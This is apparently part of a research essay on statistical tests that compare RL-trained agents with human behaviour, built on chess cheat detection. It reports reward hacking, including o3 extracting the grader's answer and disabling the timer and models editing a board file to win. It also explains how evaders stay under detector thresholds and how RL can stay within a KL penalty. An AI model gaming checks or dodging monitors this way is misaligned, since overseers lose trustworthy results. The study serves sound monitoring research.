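If RL changed nothing, the difference between the model's divergence before and after RL is zero, however inaccurate the human reference is. In the earlier failing-test example, people repair the code 70% of the time, ask 25% of the time and alter the test 5% of the time. Suppose the model before RL does the same, but the tester's reference wrongly gives 80%, 10% and 10%. The model's measured divergence is then 0.10, and a test without a baseline would report drift in a policy that matches human behavior exactly.

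After RL, the agent's shares are 65%, 1% and 34%, and its measured divergence is 0.26. The comparison correctly shows a move away from people, but puts the size of the move at 0.16 instead of the true 0.57. Using a baseline therefore prevents a false flag on an unchanged model, but the measured size of a real change can still be wrong. If the reference is wrong enough, even a move towards people could look like a move away.

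Comparison with an earlier version also needs a tolerance, because any training changes a model slightly. To measure that change, the developer could train a control version, like the one in Kaplan's experiment, for the same number of steps with a reward unrelated to the behaviour in question. If the developer starts from the model after instruction tuning, the comparison excludes any drift that instruction tuning had already caused.

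### References that fit the wrong people

A human reference can be right on average and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose a tenth of workers always ask a colleague before changing shared code, and the others never do. A reference that pools all workers would correctly give asking a probability of 10%. Over 20 such decisions, the expected total surprisal under this reference is 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A worker who always asks has a total of 46, which is a z-score of 13. The test would therefore flag every worker who always asks, as well as an agent that had learned to work exactly like them.

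Tightening the threshold would not help much against a score of 13. A better reference would use the person's earlier choices. Once someone had asked, it would assign a high probability to their asking again, and the whole series would have a surprisal of only 2.3. Where the reference can't do this, the tester can compare the agent with each group separately and flag it only if it fits none of them. This makes the test more lenient, since each added group gives an agent another way to pass.

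The best-documented false positives come from detectors of AI-written text. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

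Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes overall. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram, the best of three commercial detectors, had false-positive rates near zero across several kinds of text. But a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of a group that makes up 5% of all writers, and nobody else, its overall false-positive rate is only 1%.

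People who follow a checklist, or who are new to a job and stick to the standard method, may make choices with such low surprisal that they look much like an agent policy that RL has narrowed. Experts' choices, as in chess, can instead look too surprising.

A reference can become unsuitable even for the people it came from as time passes or circumstances change. Turk and Polson warn that comparing a player with their own past games may raise suspicion for innocent reasons if the player has improved, changed openings or switched to a different time limit. Similarly, current programmers would look strange compared with programmers recorded before a new tool became common. An agent's task may also differ from every task in the reference data, or lead to situations that few people reach, as MindGym's balloon task did.

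The most direct check is to run the finished test on new people doing the agent's tasks and count how many it flags. If the test flags none of 300 people, the true rate may still be as high as 1%. If only 20 of them work in a second language, the rate in that group could be as high as about 14%. Confirming a rate of 1 in 31,574 would take nearly 95,000 people with none flagged. For most work tasks, then, a z-score of 4 can't have the precise meaning it has in chess, where Regan could check his model against a huge number of games.

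### Checkpoints, tasks and metrics

Running more tests during an RL run makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints and tests each on 25 tasks with three metrics, for a total of 1,500 tests. If nothing has changed, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level will produce about 75 false flags. A z-score threshold of 3 in either direction will produce about four, and a threshold of 4 has roughly a 9% chance of producing at least one. To keep the chance of any false flag below 1%, the developer can divide that 1% among the 1,500 tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.5.

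This correction works even when the tests are related, as they usually are. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so an unlucky choice of tasks can affect all of them. But correcting for the number of tests does not remove errors in the reference. If the reference is wrong about one task, that task may produce a flag at all 20 checkpoints, and the repeated flags will look like confirmation.

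E-processes limit false alarms when a developer checks one agent repeatedly, but not when the developer monitors many agents. If each of 1,500 monitors has a permitted error rate of 1%, together they may raise up to 15 false alarms on average. Turk and Polson suggest averaging the monitors' running totals and raising an alarm when the average reaches 100, which keeps the combined error rate at 1% however the monitors are related. If only one total has grown, it must reach about 150,000 to trigger the alarm, which takes about 2.6 times as long as reaching 100 at the same rate of growth. The alarm also shows only that something has changed in at least one place, so the developer still has to find out where.

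A two-stage procedure like Regan's needs less data. The developer first screens all 1,500 combinations at a z-score threshold of 3, which gives about four false flags, and then retests only the flagged combinations on new tasks. If the second test requires a z-score of 2.5 in the same direction, a false flag will pass by chance about once in 161 cases, so about one full search in 40 will end with a confirmed false flag. The second stage should also use records from different people, because any errors in the old reference would also affect the scores on new tasks.

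Developers can set higher thresholds for actions with more serious consequences, as FIDE does. A z-score of 2.5 may be enough to justify reading a few transcripts, which takes little effort, but stopping an expensive training run calls for stronger evidence. Regan can calculate the probability that a flag at a given threshold is correct in chess, but developers can't yet do this for training runs. They would need to know how often RL causes a departure large enough to matter, and nobody has tested enough runs to estimate that.

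## How evaders adapt

A cheat who knows how the tests work will try to gain as much as possible from the fewest engine moves. In *Littlewood's Law*, Regan mentions critics who say his test can't catch players who use an engine on only a few critical moves per game, because their results stay within the range of chance. He accepts that if such a player's score is not statistically significant, there is no statistical case against them.

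### What one engine move is worth

Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured how much such a player could gain. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Stockfish played both sides at a rating of 1500, while a helper, Stockfish at its maximum rating of 3190, could choose a few of White's moves. White scored about 0.51 points per game without help. Each average below comes from a million games.

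| Engine moves allowed per game | Random timing | Fixed threshold | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

With a fixed threshold, the helper steps in as soon as an engine move would raise White's expected score by a set amount, about 0.2 when it can give only one move. With look-ahead, it compares the gain from an engine move now with the expected gain from waiting for a better moment. One well-timed move helps White much more than five random ones. By the Elo formula, it adds about 140 points to White's playing strength, and two such moves add about 255.

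People would gain less because they often waste an advantage. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines went on to average 0.81, while Lichess players rated about 1500 averaged 0.64. Keren subtracts the average gap between engines and people, 0.08, and estimates that one engine move would raise a person's score to 0.63, a gain of about 80 rating points. Keren calls this conservative, but the real gain may be smaller, because a well-timed engine move tends to produce large advantages like the one above, where the gap was 0.17.

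A player who uses an engine for only one or two moves per game leaves little evidence in a single tournament. Over nine games with 30 counted moves each, one engine move per game adds at most 9 matches with the engine's choices. The standard deviation for 270 moves is about 8, so the expected z-score is at most 1.1. With two engine moves per game it is at most 2.2, still below the 2.50 that FIDE requires even for supporting evidence.

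### Whether the order of moves gives a cheat away

Turk and Polson argue that the timing of the help leaves a trace of its own. For each move, their monitor records the complexity of the position, c, and the quality of the move, q. It then calculates a quantity called the Lévy area:

A = ½ × Σ (c_{t−1} × q_t − c_t × q_{t−1})

The area is positive when good moves tend to come just after hard positions. For example, if three consecutive positions have complexities of 0, 1 and 0, and the moves played in them have qualities of 0, 0 and 1, the area is 0.5. An honest player's moves get worse at the same time as positions get harder, so the area averages about zero.

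All the data are simulated. The cheats played engine-quality moves one turn after the hardest positions, in games of 40 moves. Over a match of 40 games, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor almost never detected cheats who used the engine on 5 or fewer moves per game. It detected 15% of those who used it on 8 moves, 79% at 12 moves and all of them at 20.

The one-turn delay is a questionable assumption. A real cheat who consults an engine in a hard position plays the good move in that same position. In the three-move example, this changes the qualities to 0, 1 and 0, and the area falls to zero. The monitor also uses five other areas, some of which include the running count of engine matches and might detect such a cheat. But in the simulation, the area between complexity and quality provided almost all of the signal.

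Turk and Polson also suggest that their result shows the limits of any test based on move quality. But an ordinary count of engine matches would do better against some of these cheats. If a player normally matches the engine half the time, five engine moves per game add 2.5 matches, or 100 over 40 games. The standard deviation for 1,600 moves is 20, so the expected z-score is 5. To avoid such a high score, the cheat would have to play worse on other moves.

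Turk and Polson also simulated that kind of cheat. They took honest games with Magnus Carlsen's typical accuracy and rearranged the quality of the moves so that the best ones coincided with the hardest positions. The average loss stayed at 4.27 centipawns, the match rate at 47.2% and the z-score for matches at −1.05, so this z-score distinguished the rearranged games from the honest ones no better than chance. The order-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.75 for a single game and detected 61% of the cheats within 40 games.

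Total counts can't detect a cheat who changes which moves match the engine but keeps the number of matches the same. A test that uses the probability of each individual move still can. For example, if an honest player would match the engine with a probability of 0.9 in an easy position and 0.1 in a hard one, a player who matches only in the hard position has an ordinary total of one match, but an honest player would produce that pattern only about 1% of the time.

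| | Matches only the easy move | Matches only the hard move |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 1 | 1 |
| z-score for matches | 0 | 0 |
| Probability for an honest player | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Change in the odds of cheating (k = 0.3) | × 0.72 | × 2.6 |

The last row uses the likelihood ratio that compares a human alone with a human who takes 30% of their moves from an engine. Regan's model already supplies the probabilities for this ratio, so an investigator could detect the rearrangement without measuring the order of the moves. The cheat would also find the rearrangement hard to carry out in a real game, because a forced position may offer no move that loses exactly the 20 centipawns needed to keep the average unchanged.

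Turk and Polson's recommendation to combine the two kinds of test is still sound. They compared a detector based on totals, one based on order and one that uses both. The figures are AUROCs for a single game:

| Simulated cheat | Totals | Order | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Rearranged moves | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The combined detector loses only about 0.01 against either cheat. The order-based result for rearranged moves was 0.95 here but 0.75 in the other experiment, so the figures depend heavily on the simulation's setup.

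Cheats find it harder to control evidence other than their moves, such as the clicks, window changes and time per move that online platforms record. Regan shows how to combine a z-score from such records with one from the moves, if the two are independent and equally important. Two scores of 3.5 give (3.5 + 3.5) / √2, or about 4.95, so a player who stays below 4 on each test can still have a combined score above 4.

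### How much help a fixed threshold allows

Suppose a player would match the engine on each move with probability p, but takes a of their n moves from the engine. Each engine move adds 1 − p matches on average, so the expected z-score reaches the threshold z when

a × (1 − p) = z × √(n × p(1 − p))

With z = 4 and p = 0.5, this simplifies to a = 4√n. The number of engine moves a cheat can use grows with the sample, but their share of all moves shrinks. A tolerance changes this because it allows a fixed share of the moves, however long the record is. The last column uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points, so only a surplus above that counts.

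| Moves examined | Engine moves at the threshold | With a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 1,400 (14%) |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 (0.4%) | 104,000 (10.4%) |

A cheat who uses exactly this many engine moves still has about an even chance of crossing the threshold. Without the tolerance, a cheat who wanted a 95% chance of passing would have to stop at about 25 engine moves in 100, and at about 240 in 10,000.

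The square root also makes it important to pool the evidence. An evader can hide 4,000 engine moves among 10,000 if an investigator tests them in 100 separate batches, with 40 hidden in each, but only 400 if the investigator tests all the moves together. Language agents often work in many short sessions, so the same problem arises if a tester scores each session separately.

Pooling games should eventually expose Keren's careful cheat as well. Suppose the cheat plays one engine move per game, always in a position where they would have found it only 10% of the time. This adds 0.9 engine matches per game on average, and with 30 counted moves per game, the expected z-score reaches 4 after about 150 games. With two such moves per game, it reaches 4 after about 37 games.

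But successful cheating also raises the player's rating, and with it the expected number of matches. A gain of 80 points adds about 0.4 expected matches per game, which offsets nearly half of the surplus. It then takes about 450 games for the cheat's expected z-score to reach 4. Over that many games, an honest player may easily have improved by more than the test allows for, so a high score would be weak evidence of cheating.

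A reader of *Littlewood's Law* proposed a more complete disguise, in which the cheat trains a chess program on their own past games, sets it to play slightly better than they do, and gradually raises its level. Regan replied that an undeveloped part of his model could do this, and named the result "Randomized Bob+200". Such a program would make the same kinds of mistakes as a human, in the same proportions, and its slow improvement would look like that of a hard-working player.

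### When a detector's score enters training

A trained policy can adapt to a test without intending to evade it. If a developer includes the detector's score in the reward, RL favours whatever lowers the score. Behaving more like a human lowers it, but so does behaviour that the human reference wrongly rates as common, and the training does not distinguish between the two.

The score can also influence a policy through the developer's decisions. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally human and their scores differ only by chance. On average, the lowest score will be 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. A developer who releases that checkpoint because of its low score will wrongly believe it is unusually human. If the checkpoints also differ in how human they are, repeated selection will favour both policies that play more like people and policies that happen to suit the detector.

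A penalty for departing from human behaviour can still be useful, as it was for Meta's Diplomacy agent. But a low score under the human model used for the penalty is weak evidence that the training worked. The tester needs a second human model, built from different people's records, that the developer has not used for training or for choosing between checkpoints. This model also becomes less independent each time the developer changes the policy in response to its results.

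### Why a small distance from an imitator may not be enough

The KL penalty in RL usually measures distance from a model that imitates people, not from people themselves. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) mainly argues that a policy can stay close to the imitator while doing things people would never do.

An imitator is trained on a finite amount of human behaviour, so it must leave some probability for actions that aren't in its data. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that matches the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it and an infinite one from people. RL can then raise the action's probability to 10% while increasing the KL divergence from the imitator to only about 0.37.

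Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that describes people well. Add an instruction to switch to near-maximal reward after some event that has never happened before.
2. The new program fits all past behaviour exactly as well as the old one, because the event has never occurred.
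3. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the imitator must give the new program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
4. A policy that follows the new program after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

If the instruction takes 300 bits, the total KL divergence is about 208 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Over a million decisions, that averages 0.0002 nats per decision, the same as for an agent that picks a harmless option 51% of the time when people pick it 50% of the time. More human data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows extremely slowly.

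They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An RL-trained agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence.

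GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of transcript comparisons. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total KL budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

The same total limits what a tester can learn. To reach odds of 31,574 to 1, the natural logarithm of the odds has to grow by 10.4. When the tester uses the base model as the reference, a whole conversation with a 10-nat agent raises that logarithm by at most 10 on average, even if the tester knows exactly how the agent chooses. Real teachers presumably stay silent much less often than Mixtral predicts, so a tester could detect the agent sooner by using a reference built from records of real teaching.

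The theorem describes an ideal imitator that nobody can build. The experiment shows that RL can find simple behaviour with little KL divergence, but it doesn't show that behaviour with near-maximal reward is generally simple, which is also part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability from any of several plausible models of people, and asks a human for help when the models disagree. They don't yet know how to build a practical version. Using this imitator as the human reference in a drift test would also flag more honest people, because an unusual but normal habit would get the lowest probability that any of the models assigned to it.

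### A limit on every detector

However clever a detector is, it can't extract more evidence from behaviour than the behaviour contains. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives the limit in a simple form:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

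The hypothetical coding agent chooses a repair 65% of the time, a request for help 1% of the time and an altered test 34% of the time, compared with 70%, 25% and 5% for people. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences, (5 + 24 + 29) / 2, or 29 percentage points. A test that uses one decision and wrongly flags 1% of people can therefore detect this agent at most 1% + 29% = 30% of the time.

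*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a similar limit: the AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. For the coding agent this is 0.75, and an AUROC of 0.9 would require a TV of at least 0.55. The paper argues that detection will get steadily harder as AI gets better at imitating people. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the TV between whole samples grows with the number of observations, and proves that a likelihood-ratio test using the correct probabilities reaches the limit. For the agent that picks an option 51% of the time instead of 50%, the TV is 0.01 for one decision, about 0.08 for 100 independent decisions and 0.95 for 40,000.

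If the TV is zero, no test can work. In chess this would be a serious failure, because a player who secretly uses a perfectly humanlike program is still cheating. In a test for drift, it would mean that the agent behaves like people in the recorded situations, though it could still differ elsewhere. Suppose an agent departs from human behaviour only in a situation that comes up in one task in 1,000. A sample of 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of including that situation, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect the agent at most about 11% of the time.

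A small TV also doesn't mean the difference is harmless. Cohen and colleagues warn against using TV in place of KL divergence to restrain RL. A policy with a TV of 1% from people could, 1% of the time, do something disastrous that no person would ever do. Its KL divergence from people would then be infinite.

### One decisive move and one consequential action

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of RL's gain by substituting tokens, and *Sparse but Critical* tested such substitutions in both directions. On a set of competition problems, a base model solved about 8% and an RL-trained version about 25%. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer with the trained model's choices raised the base model's score above 25%. Replacing 29 tokens per answer with the base model's choices lowered the trained model's score to about 8%.

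A tester would find many of these choices unremarkable. The inserted base-model tokens were mostly plausible, and where RL had changed the probabilities substantially, the trained model's most likely token had usually been among the base model's top three. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change in log-probability, and that RL changed the model most where its predictions had already been uncertain. Several tokens are fairly likely in those places, so switching from one to another adds little surprisal.

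The important choices may also come early. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small base model with a larger reasoning model. The tokens on which the two disagreed most strongly were most common about 5% of the way through an answer, and were over seven times as likely as other tokens to concern planning. If an agent makes an unusual choice at the start of a task, everything it does afterwards may be what a person would do in the resulting situation. These three studies used mathematics problems, so the pattern could differ in long agent runs.

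An average over a long run can hide even a very unusual action. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions, each with an expected surprisal of 1.03 and a variance of 0.133, as in the earlier three-move example. The standard deviation of their total surprisal is 2.6. If the agent then takes an action that people would take only once in 1,000 such situations, that action has a surprisal of 6.9 and raises the z-score by about 2.3. In a run of 500 decisions, the same action raises it by only 0.7.

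A chess investigator can find the decisive moves after a game because an engine can calculate how much each move changed the expected result. Nobody can do this reliably for most agent tasks, but a tester can list some consequential actions in advance, such as deleting records or altering a test, and score them separately. The tester still has to count the opportunities for each action, because one that people take once in 1,000 opportunities has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100, even if the agent takes it no more often than people do.

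Repetition also helps detection less with agents than in chess. One engine move can win a game, but a cheater who wants a much higher rating has to keep using the engine, and each game adds evidence. An agent may take an irreversible action only once, and a test that needs many examples would not catch it in time.

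## What a departure from human behaviour does and does not show

If a test flags drift and the tester has ruled out chance and errors in the reference, then the agent's choices do differ from people's. How worrying this difference is depends on why a resemblance to people would be reassuring.

### Why an imitator might be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not wipe them out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would be imitating people very badly, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate them well. The argument doesn't cover RL agents that plan over the long term. Developers train those to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and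 Hutter consider them a real extinction risk.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator acting on its own goals. One, based on a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a goal-directed subroutine could imitate people during training only so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its real goal after release. They reply that nothing in the training data gives the subroutine a reason to believe in a future after the next update. They also argue that the network would need another part to work out what a person would do. During training, the subroutine would only approve that part's output every time, which a constant could do just as well, so training should gradually overwrite the subroutine. They admit that this second argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

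David Krueger also objects that "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter answer that human data contain many actions that are far from optimal, and that an AI capable of taking over the world could tell the difference. Chess offers some support for their answer, since Maia learned human moves and did not end up playing like Stockfish.

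Nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the historical premise is weak evidence of what an ambitious person would do with that ability. The premise about extinction is stronger because it concerns what people want, although nobody has been in a position to cause extinction either.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that imitation keeps today's language models from being ruthless. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond its human data, as artificial superintelligence (ASI) would require. He says that inventing whole new sciences would require searching for actions that bring about a desired result, and that such a search is ruthless unless somebody finds a way to restrain it. A commenter objected that people invent things without being ruthless, so a good enough imitator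 could too. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but can't imitate how that person learns something new.

Current agents mix imitation with RL, because developers apply RL to an imitator. A penalty for moving away from the imitator is not a reliable safeguard, as Cohen and colleagues showed with the silent teacher they trained. However, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee for an imitator that keeps learning from a person. If an event would be unlikely with the person acting, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting.

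A measured distance from people gives a similar limit. If TV is the total variation distance, then for any kind of conduct

P(agent does it) ≤ P(person does it) + TV

The hypothetical coding agent's total variation distance (TV) from human behaviour is 29 percentage points. The whole distance comes from the agent altering tests more often than people, who sometimes alter them too. An agent that, 29% of the time, did something people never do would have the same TV. Drift therefore weakens a guarantee based on similarity to human behaviour, but it doesn't show that anything terrible has become likely.

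### Whether safe motives have to be human

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AIs a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. They think a superintelligence acting on those drives would take over and create a world of almost no value to people.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that this is a problem for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, and that developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown. Their reasons for rejecting these options can be strange, as long as they reject them in the dangerous situations they actually meet. Image classifiers can be reliable enough at recognising cats even though they make some mistakes that no person would. Similarly, an AI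 might follow what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. How dangerous this is depends on which cases those are.

Carlsmith also argues that human values would not remove the danger. If the usual argument for expecting AI takeover is right, an AI with perfect long-term values would take over too, because control would help it promote them. But he accepts that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on them to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

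Byrnes is more attracted to giving AIs human-like motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. He sees people's social and moral drives as a possible starting point, but nobody yet knows how to write them as code.

A drift test measures behaviour, so an agent with schmonesty instead of honesty would pass it wherever the two concepts agree. If Carlsmith is right, testers should concentrate on situations where a difference would do serious damage, even if those situations add little to the average distance from human behaviour. If Byrnes is right, the average may matter more, but only as indirect evidence about the drives behind the agent's behaviour.

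### Useful departures and harmful human habits

Developers train agents partly to avoid human weaknesses. Suppose people checking invoices tire and catch only 85% of errors late in the day, while an agent still catches 99%. Out of 400 late errors, people would catch 340 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the agent catches 396. Its z-score is nearly 8, far above FIDE's threshold for convicting a chess player, only because it doesn't get tired. Some of the tendency to make textbook-correct choices is equally harmless.

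Human behaviour can also be harmful. If people alter 5% of failing tests and an agent does the same, its KL divergence from people is zero, yet it would alter 50,000 of every million failing tests. A chess reference built from online games would similarly include cheating if about 1 in 50 players cheat, as Regan estimates. A test of human-likeness cannot flag an agent that lies or cheats as often as people do, so such actions need their own fixed limit.

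### Four explanations for a flag

| Departure | Tests likely to react | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | Measures of quality, and surprisal in either direction | The results hold up under checks that were not part of the reward |
| Change of style | Surprisal of exact words or small steps | The flag disappears when equivalent actions are merged, and the results are unchanged |
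| Exploitation of the reward | Implausibly high scores, or a separate count of actions such as altering tests | Closing the loophole lowers the score, and the real work is no better |
| Change in what the agent pursues | Possibly none in ordinary tasks | The agent seeks the same result by different means in unrelated situations |

Exploitation can look like better performance because both can raise the score. Searching for high scores also misses failed attempts at exploitation. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, recorded attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models. Only eight of those 38 runs earned any reward.

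A test of individual moves can also miss exploitation. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, and some edited the file that stored the board so that they were one move from winning. Almost any person would then play the winning move, so it would have very low surprisal. The departure from human behaviour was the edit, which isn't among the legal moves that the test scores.

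Exploitation is also hard to separate from a change in what the agent pursues, because an agent that games one faulty grader may only have learned a trick. Comparing paired situations can help distinguish the two. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had models act as an email assistant that decides which messages the user should read. One message suggested replacing the email assistant, and in a control version it suggested replacing the user's Slack assistant. If a model hides the first message more often than the second, a general habit of hiding such suggestions cannot explain the difference.

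Another of the eight settings measured whether a customer-service model was less likely to send a rating link to angry customers than to friendly ones. Human staff have the same incentive to avoid bad ratings, so the model's behaviour might not look unusual compared with theirs.

In four pairs of models, the version with more RL gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version it came from. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the effect may be tricks carried over from training on code, but the smaller increase elsewhere suggests that the models also learned something more general. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found the highest exploit rate, 13.9%, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL without first learning from human demonstrations. Two Claude models were also trained with RL and had an exploit rate of zero, so the amount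 of imitation explains at most part of the difference.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports four confirmed cases of gaming in 4,352 runs of an agent for office work. All four came from the same task, and the paper attributes them more to defects in the task and its grading than to any strategy of the model's. This is plausible, but an agent that used every loophole it found would produce the same pattern if only one task had a loophole. Planting loopholes in other tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

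### How o3 gamed its timer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents a clear case. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code measured the program's speed and compared its output with a correct answer calculated beforehand. o3 wrote a program that searched the running scoring code for this answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step the timer needed to measure the real running time, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

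The code o3 wrote skipped the calculation that the model was supposed to speed up, which rules out both better performance and a mere change of style. A test based only on quality would have rated the code as brilliant work. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in this way. On rare occasions people cheated by starting their clock late, which models can't do, so different opportunities to cheat may explain part of the gap between people and models.

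It is less clear whether o3 had come to pursue high scores as a goal. When the evaluators asked whether its plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences. Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely explanation. But o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so the behaviour most likely carried over from training. Either a learned habit of attacking graders or a general aim of scoring well could produce it.

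o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second set, where it could see all the scoring code. Suppose people cheat in 0.1% of runs. Even if the tester knew both rates, a likelihood ratio would need about 1,360 runs to reach odds of 31,574 to 1 that the runs came from o3 and not from people. A single transcript can show that o3 cheated in that run.

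The problem persisted a year later, when METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability.

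### Why choices alone don't reveal motives

A tester might hope to infer an agent's goal from enough ordinary choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it values, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy:

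π = p(R)

Even an observer who knows the policy π exactly cannot work out R. Any reward function fits if the planner ignores it and always produces π. Three very simple explanations fit every policy:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent values exactly what it does, and its planner picks the most valued action.
- The agent dislikes exactly what it does, and its planner picks the least valued action.

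Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these three explanations are hardly more complex than the policy itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the agent has the opposite goal and plans to defeat that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but their reasoning also applies to an AI's policy. The hypothetical coding agent's choices fit an agent that started with human habits and now values passing tests, but they fit equally well an agent that values nothing and makes the same choices out of habit.

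In everyday life, people get around this by assuming that others are fairly good at getting what they want. The same assumption makes paired situations informative, and it is reasonable for a capable agent. But a tester has to make it independently of the recorded choices, because no number of them can establish it. Similarly, a chess player's z-score can't show whether the player had a phone, an accomplice or an official rating that was too low.

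### Choosing which runs to read

Choice statistics can still help people decide which runs to read. METR used unusually high scores for this purpose, along with a language model that searched transcripts for cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed every flagged run. In one set of runs by an older model, high scores led to three real cases and the language model led to four, and two of these cases were found by both methods. If the methods worked independently, the estimated total would be about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five found. The true number could be higher, because blatant cheating is probably easier for both methods to catch.

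Reviewers could use a drift score in the same way. Suppose 1.3% of 10,000 runs contain an attempted exploit, as in *OWE-Bench*, and reviewers have time to read 200. A random selection would include two or three of the 130 attempts. If a drift score flags 80% of the attempts and 5% of the other runs, it will flag about 600 runs, and a random 200 of those would include about 35 attempts.

People should also read some runs that were not flagged, to learn what the score misses. OpenAI ran a cheating classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the 15 with the highest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. Even if none of the 10 random queries involved cheating, up to 26% of the rest still could, so a useful check needs a larger random sample.

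When readers find a model exploiting faulty scoring code, METR suggests repairing the code rather than penalising the behaviour, because a penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A drift score that falls during training could likewise mean that the model is cheating less or that it has learned to avoid detection. Reading more transcripts may not show which has happened, because as models improve, reviewers will find it harder to tell a clever solution from an exploit.
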